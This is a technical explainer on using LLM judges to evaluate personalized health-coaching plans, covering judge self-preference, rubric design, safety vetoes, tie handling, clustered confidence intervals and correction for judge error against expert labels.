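| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. A Claude judge could therefore put a Claude-based health coach at a disadvantage. Answers count as "equally good" here if their combined scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If those two models undervalue a style that LongCat writes in and likes, some of LongCat's 31 points reflect a fair difference of opinion.

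Judges can also favor text from their own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no judge saw its own text, but each saw text from its own family. The researchers compared how much support the same family's text got from different judges. Qwen's text received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Averaged over the four families, the advantage was 6.7 points, more than the 4 points lost to position bias in the earlier example. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for length and for blind human verdicts.

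Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it reads, and text from a judge's own family was on average about twice as predictable to it, per fragment, as other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference. If it does, it could matter even when neither text comes from the judge's family. A fitted plan repeats facts that the judge has just read in Marta's record, which might make it easier to predict than the generic plan. None of these studies tested that.

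The simplest protection is to have one model write both plans, as in Marta's test. If the judge favors that model's style, both plans then benefit about equally. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used this approach to compare ways of looking up documents. GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers, so it could also serve as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still checked a sample of 50 questions.

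When the arms use different models, the judge should come from a third model family. Itzhak and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, and the first two were also contestants. They later recalculated the results using only Qwen3-14B's votes. The figures below come from programming questions rewritten to suit each user.

| GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B | All three judges | All three, with reversals as ties | Qwen3-14B only |
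|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Intermediate learner | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| AI researcher | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Advanced developer | 58% | 56% | 40% |

Changing the treatment of order barely affected the results, apart from a 6-point drop for the researcher. Removing the contestants from the judging panel cut the researcher's figure by more than half and reversed the winner for the advanced developer. This isn't clean evidence of self-preference, because the recalculation also replaced a panel of three with one fairly small model, which may have its own biases. The two excluded judges would also have been biased in opposite directions, each toward its own answers. Still, the 58% depended on which models were judging, and reporting it alone would have hidden that. Against GPT-4o, a weaker opponent, GPT-5.1 won 75% to 96% of comparisons even without its own votes.

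Yang and colleagues offer a remedy for developers who can't change the judge. They had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average in the models with a strong bias, leaving about two-thirds of it.

### Trying another judge or another prompt

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used a second judge and reworded prompts to check its results for P-GRPO, a training method meant to stop a model from learning only the majority's tastes. The judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 2 27B, compared texts by a model trained this way with texts by one trained the standard way, without knowing which was which. The models' tasks were to describe the song a listener would probably play next and to write a book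 review. Each judge compared the pairs under three differently worded prompts.

| P-GRPO's win rate | Judge | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | GPT-OSS-120B | 51.8% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| Music | Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Books | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Books | Gemma 2 27B | 75.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Wang and colleagues point out that P-GRPO stays above 50% in every cell. This is convincing for the books, where the lowest figure is 67.3%. For the music, 50.1% is a draw, and the other figures are so close to 50% that interpreting them depends on the number of pairs and the confidence interval. The book result is also weaker evidence of personalization than it seems, because the data had no user profiles and the researchers grouped reviewers by star rating instead.

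The two judges agreed only moderately on individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.52 for music and 0.46 for books. If two judges each favour the same arm in 70% of pairs, with no ties, their win rates are identical, but a kappa of 0.46 means that they disagree on about 23 pairs out of 100. That level of agreement can be acceptable when a developer is choosing between two systems, but it is a poor basis for choosing which of two plans to send to a user such as Marta.

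Itzhak and colleagues' judges agreed no more closely, matching 78% of the time with an average kappa of 0.39. Both figures were lowest for the AI researcher, whose results also changed most when the contestants were removed. The small human check on the rewritten questions was inconclusive, so it doesn't show which judge to believe.

Adding more judges helps if they make different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Three judges that all reward a confident tone will agree on the same wrong answers. The choice of judges also matters. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's make-up from an equal mix of the four families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. The full panel matched the human verdict on only 57% of the items on which two human raters agreed, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42%. Stronger judges should do better than these.

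Rewording the prompt is easier than finding another judge, but the effect is hard to predict. The strict criteria gave GPT-OSS-120B's lowest figure for music and Gemma's highest, and no single wording was neutral. It is safest to write two or three versions before seeing any results, run them all, and report each win rate. Otherwise a developer can keep adjusting the prompt until the favoured arm wins, perhaps without meaning to.

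The versions of the prompt must also mean the same thing. A judge could reasonably give different answers to "Which plan is better for her?" and "Which plan makes better use of her record?", even though the two questions look similar.

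## How does the rubric decide what counts as personalized?

A rubric is the set of written criteria the judge applies. The prompt for Marta's plans contained a very short one: the facts in her record should sensibly change what the plan has her do. If a developer words the criteria differently, the same judge can pick a different winner from the same plans.

### Four ways to ask about Marta's plans

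The shortest version asks for one overall preference.

```
Which plan is better for this person? Answer A, B or TIE.
```

The judge has to weigh Marta's knee against everything else, including how pleasant the plan is to read, and the developer can't see how it weighed them. But the judge can also respond to things nobody thought to list, such as a schedule with no rest days.

A developer can instead ask for a preference on each criterion.

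```
Answer A, B or TIE on each line.
FIT        Which plan adapts better to the facts in her record?
SAFETY     Which plan is less likely to injure her?
ADHERENCE  Which plan is she more likely to keep up for 12 weeks?
```

The fitted plan might win on fit and safety but lose on adherence because it involves trips to a pool. The developer then needs a rule for combining the three verdicts into one, and should choose it before seeing any results. A simple majority would let a plan win on fit and adherence even if it were more likely to injure her.

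With anchored scores, the judge rates each plan on a scale that describes every point in words.

```
How well does the plan fit this person?
1  It uses no facts from her record, or gets one wrong.
2  It mentions facts, but the advice would be the same without them.
3  It adapts to one important fact and misses another.
4  It adapts to every important fact, but omits amounts or timing.
5  It adapts to every important fact and gives amounts and timing.
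```

A checklist replaces the scale with many yes-or-no items.

```
Answer YES or NO for each plan.
1  Does it hold off running until stairs no longer hurt?
2  Does it begin with exercise that spares the knee?
3  Does its sleep advice start from her current 5.5 hours?
4  Does it say what to do after a very short night?
5  Does her record support every claim the plan makes about her?
```

The generic plan scores 1 on the scale and passes only the last checklist item, which it passes because it makes no claims about her. The fitted plan scores 5 and passes every item. The format hardly matters when plans are this different, but it matters more if the judge compares two fitted plans and only one has advice about short nights. Both could score 5, the checklist would separate them by one item, and an overall preference might depend on which plan sounded friendlier.

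Scores are also a coarse way to compare plans. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing health agents, compared scores from a jury of LLMs with those of licensed clinicians. The two were within one point of each other in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being scored, which is about as close as clinicians came to one another. This test is lenient, because two raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within a point 52% of the time, or 78% if both used only the top three scores. If two plans both deserve a 4, a one-point error on either would make one wrongly appear better.

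### Breaking a broad question into precise ones

In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues (2025) developed Adaptive Precise Boolean rubrics and tested them on questions about metabolic health, which covers diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. The method replaces a few complex targets with a larger number of precise yes-or-no questions. To keep the work manageable, raters use a minimal set of questions meant to expose gaps in the response. In Marta's case, "How well does the plan use her health data?" could become "Does the bedtime advice start from 5.5 hours?" and "Does the exercise allow for her knee?"

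Compared with Likert scales, on which raters choose a degree such as 1 to 5, the method produced higher agreement among experts, among non-experts and in automated ratings, and it took about half the time. These gains are useful, but raters can agree on every item of a list that omits the most important thing about the person.

CheckEval, a checklist method for evaluating text in general, provides similar evidence. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), its yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45 on a measure with a maximum of 1. The review also describes a study in which models covered over two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

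*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finer rubrics make a judge more accurate. Three judges had to find medical answers that omitted something important for the patient's safety. Clinicians had marked 34% of the 540 answers in one collection as incomplete. The results below are for GPT-5 Mini, the strongest judge.

| Rubric | Incomplete answers caught | Alarms that were correct | AUC |
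|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 52% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Anchored five-point scale | 93% | 35% | 0.56 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 100% | 34% | 0.50 |

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The checklist looks perfect in the first column only because the judge flagged nearly every answer. The finer rubrics made the judge stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. In a comparison of two plans, extra strictness lowers both scores and doesn't help identify the better plan.

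This doesn't show that checklists are useless. A language model wrote the items for this collection from two similar example questions, and the items may have been poor. The judges were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and an answer can be complete without fitting the person who asked.

Items can instead come from an expert's rules and the person's own data. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 76 invented patients with one to three conditions. The researchers first used 53 rules to calculate targets, such as energy and protein intake, from each patient's age, weight, diagnoses and test results. A dietitian reviewed the rules and corrected four. She also reviewed 35 templates for checklist items and rejected three. A program then filled the blanks in the remaining templates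 with each patient's numbers.

The rubric had 816 items, between 4 and 20 per patient. Of these, 640 stated what the advice had to include, such as 0.55 to 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight for one patient. Another 116 stated what it had to avoid, such as bread in a meal plan for someone with celiac disease. The last 60 covered conflicts between conditions. For a patient with obesity and kidney disease, for example, the advice had to follow the protein limit for the kidneys rather than the high-protein target for weight loss. For each item, the judges answered yes, partial or no and had to quote the shortest passage that justified the verdict. The dietitian rated a sample without seeing the judges' grades and agreed with them on 90% of the items in it.

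The conflict items come closest to what personalization means, because a model can't resolve them by following each guideline separately. They were also harder for the proprietary models, which covered 81% to 92% of the weighted checklist but fully resolved only 57% to 89% of the conflicts. Marta wants to train harder but needs to protect her knee, so her checklist should include an item on how the plan resolves that conflict.

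### SHARP: a framework for personal health models

In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) combined yes-or-no questions with scales in a framework called SHARP (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization). They used it on Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chat feature with about 13,300 users that answered questions about their wearable data. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes how the company used SHARP to validate its health coach, with over a million human annotations.

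These are some of the questions for human raters:

| Principle | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How much harm could follow if the user acts on the response? | None to severe |
| Helpfulness | How helpful is the response? | Five levels |
| Accuracy | Does it contain factual errors? | Yes or no |
| Relevance | Is it based on personal data? | Yes or no |
| Personalization | Does it extract and use stored personal data correctly? | Yes or no |

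Fifteen physicians and scientists rated safety and scientific accuracy, and eighteen raters without specialist training rated the other qualities. The researchers also tested how question format and written guidelines affect agreement among such raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. Yes-or-no questions had a median alpha of 0.28 and Likert scales 0.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written guidelines raised the median from 0.05 to 0.75.

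In a separate comparison, raters who had only the guidelines reached 0.22. Adding training documents raised this to 0.32, and interactive practice with feedback raised it to 0.80. Guidelines alone gave 0.75 in the other comparison, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. Still, for these raters, clear instructions and practice seem to have mattered more than the choice between a scale and a yes-or-no question. For an LLM judge, the nearest equivalents are definitions and worked examples in the prompt.

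Winslow and colleagues built LLM judges for the SHARP categories, including personalization, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained instructions, the possible answers and a few rated examples. The team compared the judges' ratings with human ratings using accuracy, kappa and other measures, but published none of the figures. SHARP is therefore useful as a list of questions, but it isn't evidence that an LLM judge answers them as people do. Winslow and colleagues recommend automated ratings for well-defined criteria and human ratings for subjective or high-risk ones. They place personalization among the qualities that human generalists are best suited to rate.

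### Giving the judge an expert's notes

A judge may apply the criteria more reliably if it is told what an expert would look for. Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues tested this approach on longevity advice in *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*. They invented 25 people, each with a set of biomarkers and a question about whether to try something like fasting, exercise or a supplement. For each person, the judge received a list of keywords and a commentary on what a good response should contain. In some tests of correctness, it also received the right yes-or-no recommendation. One researcher drafted this material, and four experts reviewed it in three rounds.

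The researchers presented each of the 25 cases in eight ways and combined each version with five sets of instructions, producing 1,000 test cases. Seven models answered each test case four times with extracts from research papers and four times without, giving 56,000 responses. GPT-4o mini then gave each response a pass or fail for comprehensiveness, correctness, usefulness, explainability and safety.

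The notes matter most when the obvious advice is wrong, because a judge without them might miss the warning signs in a profile and reward an appealing fasting plan. Five of the profiles pointed to a possible hormonal disorder that needed attention before any longevity program. Four others described older people whose heart, bone or muscle disease ruled out the intervention.

To test the judge, GPT-4o mini, a human rater made 1,000 blind judgments of sampled responses. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.63 for safety to 0.81 for correctness, which is good for a small, older model. However, the rater was the researcher who had drafted the cases and the notes, so the result shows that the model could apply the notes much as the person who wrote them did. Independent clinicians might have agreed with it less.

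DeLucia and colleagues faced a more extreme version of this problem. Their checklist judges reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with clinician-written criteria. But another model had used those same criteria to decide which answers counted as complete, so the researchers excluded the result as circular.

For Marta, a health coach might note that running should wait until stairs stop hurting, that exercise should spare the knee until then, and that her sleep should increase gradually. The coach should write this before seeing either plan, and leave room for other good solutions. If the coach writes "swimming" instead of "exercise that spares the knee", the judge may mark down a plan that sensibly uses a rowing machine. An expert also has to write a note for every person in the test, which is easier to arrange for 25 people than for thousands.

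### Why safety needs its own gate

Suppose the judge scores the generic plan 5 for clarity, tone, motivation and practicality, but 1 for safety because it has Marta running on an injured knee. Its average is 4.2, so it beats a plainer plan that scores 4 on everything, including safety.

*Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes a framework that rules out this kind of trade-off. For people with cancer, fasting, a restrictive diet or the wrong supplement can be dangerous, so a serious safety concern raises a veto flag that good scores elsewhere can't offset. The framework was proposed in October 2026 and has not yet been validated. Its logic is sound, but nobody has yet shown that experts or LLM judges would apply the flags consistently.

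Giving safety more weight doesn't solve the problem. Göz and colleagues counted critical checklist items double, so meeting two ordinary items could still make up for failing a critical one. Sensibly, they also had the judges list harmful recommendations separately. The GPT and Claude models had the fewest safety-critical flags, but still had them in 5% to 8% of responses. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* reports a similar pattern in experts' ratings of diet plans for a hormonal and metabolic condition of the ovaries, where models with higher rubric scores still posed some risk.

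A softer version of the gate limits the total score. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, the automated judge scored twelve qualities from 1 to 5, but any major safety or accuracy flag capped the overall score at 2. The researchers also reported the uncapped score, which shows how much the gate changed the result. In a pairwise test, a plan that fails the gate should lose to one that passes. If both fail, the developer should report a double failure, because a tie would hide the danger.

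The gate should cover only faults that could do serious harm. The coaching study's flags included a missing medical disclaimer, which is a much smaller problem than unsafe advice. Li and colleagues describe a study that used a single 1-to-5 safety scale for disclaimers, referrals to a professional and avoidance of harmful advice. On such a scale, a plan that tells Marta to run could still earn points for telling her to see a doctor.

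False alarms also matter, because a veto overrides everything else. If the judge wrongly flags one safe plan in twenty, it will flag at least one plan in about 10% of pairs where both are safe. In *PatientAgentBench*, the LLM jury and clinicians agreed least on safety, and Jarchow and colleagues also found the lowest kappa for safety. It therefore makes sense for a clinician to check every flag and a sample of the plans that passed.

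### Criteria that reward the wrong thing

Some criteria give credit for mentioning personal data, regardless of what the plan does with it. SHARP's relevance question is whether the response is based on personal data. A literal judge might answer yes for a plan that begins, "You sleep 5.5 hours a night and sprained your knee seven weeks ago," and then has Marta running on Monday. SHARP's personalization question is better because it is about whether the data is used correctly, but a judge could still count quoting the data accurately as correct use.

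Users of Fitbit Insights explorer rated responses more highly when the responses referred to the users' own data, but they saw little value in information that was obvious or already available elsewhere in the app. It is safer for the rubric to ask about the advice itself, for example, "Would the exercises be different if the user had not injured her knee?"

Only one arm was equipped to meet certain other criteria. In the coaching study, only one arm received projections of the user's health with and without a change in habits, and one criterion was whether the plan contrasted the benefits of change with carrying on as before. Coaches said yes for 73.5% of the plans written with projections and 5.7% of the others. Clinicians said yes for 92.2% and 7.8%.

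Those gaps mostly confirm that the projections appeared in the text. Plans in both arms could combine several signals from the watch, and coaches gave the top rating for this to 49.0% of plans with projections and 48.6% of those without. Clinicians saw a difference in how well the plans used the person's baseline data (72.2% against 52.2%), but it was far smaller than the gap for contrasting the plan with carrying on as before. The projections may still motivate people, but showing that would require evidence of what users do.

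A single criterion of this kind can decide a whole comparison. Suppose a checklist gives each arm 35 wins in 100 pairs, with 30 ties, so both have a win rate of 50% when a tie counts as half a win. The generic arm wins 15 of its pairs by only one item. The developer now adds an item that only the fitted arm can pass, and it always does. All 30 ties become wins for the fitted arm, and the 15 narrow losses become ties. Its win rate rises to 72.5%, although the plans are unchanged.

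Marta's test needs particular care because only the fitted arm receives her record. The generic arm could pass "Does the plan mention her sleep data?" only by guessing. "Would this plan be safe for her knee?" is fairer, because a cautious generic plan could start everyone on a bicycle and pass. Before the test, the developer should check whether each arm could meet each criterion with the information it has. Criteria that fail this check can still be reported, but separately from the comparison.

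## What does a win rate mean, and how should it be reported?

After the judge has applied the criteria to every pair, the developer needs a figure that sums up the verdicts. The usual one is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an arm wins, with each tie counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose 100 users like Marta each get a fitted plan and a generic one. The judge picks the fitted plan 45 times and the generic plan 25 times, and rates the other 30 pairs as ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each arm, the fitted arm's win rate is (45 + 15) / 100, or 60%, and the generic arm's is 40%. A win rate of 50% would mean that neither arm is ahead.

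### What to do with ties

Other ways of handling the 30 ties give very different results.

| Treatment of the ties | Fitted arm's result |
|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | 60% |
| Leave ties out | 64% (45 of 70) |
| Count outright wins only | 45% |
| Ask again without allowing ties, and the judge picks the fitted plan in 24 of the 30 | 69% |

The fitted plan won almost twice as often as it lost, but the 45% makes this look like a defeat. The 64% describes only the pairs in which the judge saw a difference, which can be far fewer than the total. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimates win rates from about 55,000 human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties removes more than a quarter of the votes, leaving 39,716.

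As on MT-Bench, leaving out ties can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results of known relevance, and a verdict that changed when the results were swapped counted as a tie. Every model was more than 85% accurate when ties were excluded, but ties made up roughly 24% to 45% of the verdicts.

Forcing a choice is riskier with a weak judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small judges compared pairs of good answers and often picked winners even though their own average scores for the answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. A strong judge may have a real preference that its scores are too coarse to show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it almost always chose one, even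 though it could declare a tie. These choices were more useful than its scores for finding the better answer.

The judges in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) mostly scored answers separately, but when two totals were equal, the researchers asked the same judge to choose between the answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when swapping the order of the answers reverses the judge's choice. On average, this gives the same win rate as counting half a win for each answer, but it adds noise.

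Whether a high tie rate is a problem depends on the pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content, but as a failure to detect a difference when one is moderately better. A developer can check which kind of tie a judge is giving by including some pairs of plans that differ only in wording and some in which a coach has introduced a clear fault into one plan.

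### What majority votes change

Researchers often run the judge several times on each pair. They can average the verdicts or count the pair as a win for whichever arm won most of the runs. These methods can produce very different win rates.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs turns a slight but widespread preference into a larger win rate than averaging does. Suppose that, for every pair, the judge picks the fitted plan 60% of the time. Averaging gives a win rate of about 60%, however many runs there are, while a majority vote gives about 68% with five runs and 75% with eleven. If the judge instead always picks the fitted plan for 60 of 100 users and always picks the generic one for the other 40, both methods give 60%.

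The same thing happens with human raters. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, five lifestyle coaches each compared plans written with and without health projections for 49 cases. They chose the plan with projections in 175 of 245 verdicts, or 71.4%. A majority of the coaches chose it in 43 of the 49 cases, or 87.8%. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the second might think that coaches almost never preferred the plan without projections, when they preferred it in more than a quarter of verdicts.

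Setting the judge's temperature to 0 can have a similar effect, because the judge then always gives its most likely verdict. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with one-word answers in which the model's chance of being correct varies evenly across questions from one third to 1. The average score is 67%, but at temperature 0 it rises to 75%. Miller recommends not changing the temperature and averaging several runs instead.

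The number of runs needed depends on the judge and the pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, an average of 13.6% of a question's runs differed from its most common verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with a clearer difference should need fewer runs.

Extra runs don't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that majority voting does not reliably improve accuracy. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 cases in which one model was expected to beat another, running every judge ten times. In seven cases, the expected result did not hold up under every judge. The judges disagreed with one another in three of the seven, and all contradicted the expected result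 in two. Only the other two failed because a judge's own verdicts were unstable, which more runs can solve.

### Better than what, and by how much?

A win rate depends on the opponent. Winning 90% of comparisons against a plan that has Marta running on an injured knee may be less impressive than winning 55% against an experienced coach's plan. A developer who wants to know whether the advice is good enough to use needs a separate measure, such as the share of plans that pass the safety gate.

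The win rate also ignores the size of each win. Suppose one system writes slightly clearer plans than another for 90 out of 100 users, but tells the remaining 10, who have injuries, to start running too soon. A judge that decided every pair correctly would give that system a 90% win rate, but most developers would be wrong to choose it.

Relative improvements are even harder to interpret. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that its method improves the win rate for new users by 110.2%. That could mean a rise from 10% to 21% or from 45% to 95%, and reporting both win rates would show the actual change.

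The Bradley-Terry model can combine results against different opponents. It gives each system a strength β and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal β_A − β_B. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69%. The model can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

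### Preferences that run in a circle

A circle of this kind doesn't always mean that the judge has made a mistake. Suppose Marta has three plans, ranked here on three qualities:

| | Protects the knee | Improves sleep | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Plan B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Plan C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that picks whichever plan is better on most qualities can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) distinguishes circles like this, which come from real trade-offs, from circles caused by random errors. Its method for filtering out unreliable verdicts assumes that most circles are errors, which is doubtful for health advice if the judge has to weigh safety against convenience.

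Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for inconsistencies in LLM judges' preferences among three models at a time on general instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, whatever the gap. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also compared a stronger and a weaker judge and found fewer such inconsistencies with the stronger one, GPT-4o. That paper notes that people's preferences can be circular too.

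How common circles seem depends on how researchers count them. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, circles appeared in only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible groups of three, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. The second figure is higher because eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even a low rate will produce a circle in many documents. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a broader definition that also includes cases in which A beats B and B beats C, but C ties with A.

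These inconsistencies rarely change the overall result. Xu and colleagues found no circle in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, but the ranking depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. These judges are old, and the stronger ones were more consistent, so circles are probably a minor problem in late 2026. Circles can't arise between two arms, but a developer choosing among three or more health coaches should compare every pair directly.

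### Why 300 verdicts can be worth 136

Suppose the developer tests 60 users with five questions each, and the fitted arm wins 60% of the 300 comparisons. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 66%.

But the five verdicts for one user are related. A system that overlooks Marta's knee in one answer may well overlook it in the others. Suppose the correlation between verdicts for the same user is 0.3, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. For m verdicts per user and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

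design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, which raises it to 4.2 points and widens the interval to about 52% to 68%. The 300 verdicts carry as much information as 300 / 2.2, or about 136, independent ones. If the correlation were above roughly 0.56, the interval would include 50%.

Adding questions per user doesn't make the win rate much more precise. With 20 questions for each of the 60 users, the 1,200 verdicts would be equivalent to about 179 independent ones, compared with about 545 if they came from 240 users with five questions each.

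Real data can be even more strongly clustered. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct calculation can use a formula or resampling. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters. In this test, it would draw 60 users at random with replacement, keep all five verdicts for each, recalculate the win rate and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ties need no special treatment, because each verdict counts as 1, ½ or 0.

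Repeated runs and order swaps belong to the same cluster as the original verdict. Averaging them reduces the judge's random variation, with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two runs cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

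The usual clustered formulas also need enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50, below which the intervals tend to be too narrow. The longevity test by Jarchow and colleagues has only 25 invented people. For small clustered samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found more reliable intervals with a Bayesian model that includes the clusters than with the standard methods.

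Some results remain highly significant after accounting for clustering. The coaching study's significance test treated all 245 of the coaches' verdicts as independent and gave a p-value of about 1 in 70 billion. A test that counts only the majority verdict for each of the 49 cases gives about 1 in 17 million.

### When the judge disagrees with experts

A narrow interval shows how precisely the developer has measured the judge's preference. The experts' preference may be different. Let q be the share of pairs in which experts would prefer arm A. The judge picks A in a share s of those pairs, and picks B in a share t of the pairs in which experts would prefer B. Ignoring ties, A wins in two ways: the judge correctly picks it, or wrongly picks it when experts would prefer B. The observed win rate p is therefore

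p = qs + (1 − q)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives p = q(s + t − 1) + (1 − t), and so

q = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge reports a 60% win rate for A. If s and t are both 0.75, the experts' rate is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. If s is 0.9 and t is 0.6, it is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%, and experts prefer the other arm. Here is how 1,000 pairs produce the same 60% in both cases:

| | s = 0.75, t = 0.75 | s = 0.9, t = 0.6 |
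|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer A | 700 | 400 |
| Judge picks A and experts agree | 525 | 360 |
| Judge picks A but experts prefer B | 75 | 240 |
| Total picks for A | 600 | 600 |
| Judge and experts agree overall | 750 | 720 |

Overall agreement is 75% in one case and 72% in the other, so it barely reflects the fact that the second result points to the wrong arm. It matters whether the judge's errors favor one arm. If a judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.6 compared two arms that experts liked equally, A would still win 65% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this idea in a hypothesis test for a model's failure rate, replacing the original threshold with one adjusted for the judge's errors. In a pairwise test, the developer could claim that experts prefer A only if A won significantly more than 65% of comparisons, instead of 50%.

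In practice, judges can err more often in one direction than the other. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges against 6,853 pass-or-fail decisions by physicians. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did.

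A judge's error rates can also change with the opponent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with people's votes on Claude Opus 4 and several rivals. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, s was 0.82 and t was 0.64, while against Qwen3-235B they were 0.64 and 0.50. People preferred Claude to Qwen in 45% of pairs, but a judge with the Qwen rates would pick Claude in about 56%. Each pair of rates comes from fewer than 50 votes, so the values are uncertain.

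### Using a sample labelled by experts

To estimate s and t, the developer has experts judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Among the pairs in which experts prefer A, s is the share in which the judge also picks A, and t is the equivalent share for B. These estimates go into the formula for q, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, applies it to GPT-4o's judgements after checking a sample of 100.

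Estimating s and t adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues include it in the variance of q. In the notation used here, n is the number of pairs seen only by the judge, and m_A and m_B are the numbers of labelled pairs in which experts prefer A and B:

variance of q = [p(1 − p)/n + q²s(1 − s)/m_A + (1 − q)²t(1 − t)/m_B] / (s + t − 1)²

This variance can be very large when s + t is close to 1. The judge's choice is then almost unrelated to the experts', and the denominator is near zero, which magnifies every sampling error.

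Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the experts' own win rate and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

q = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

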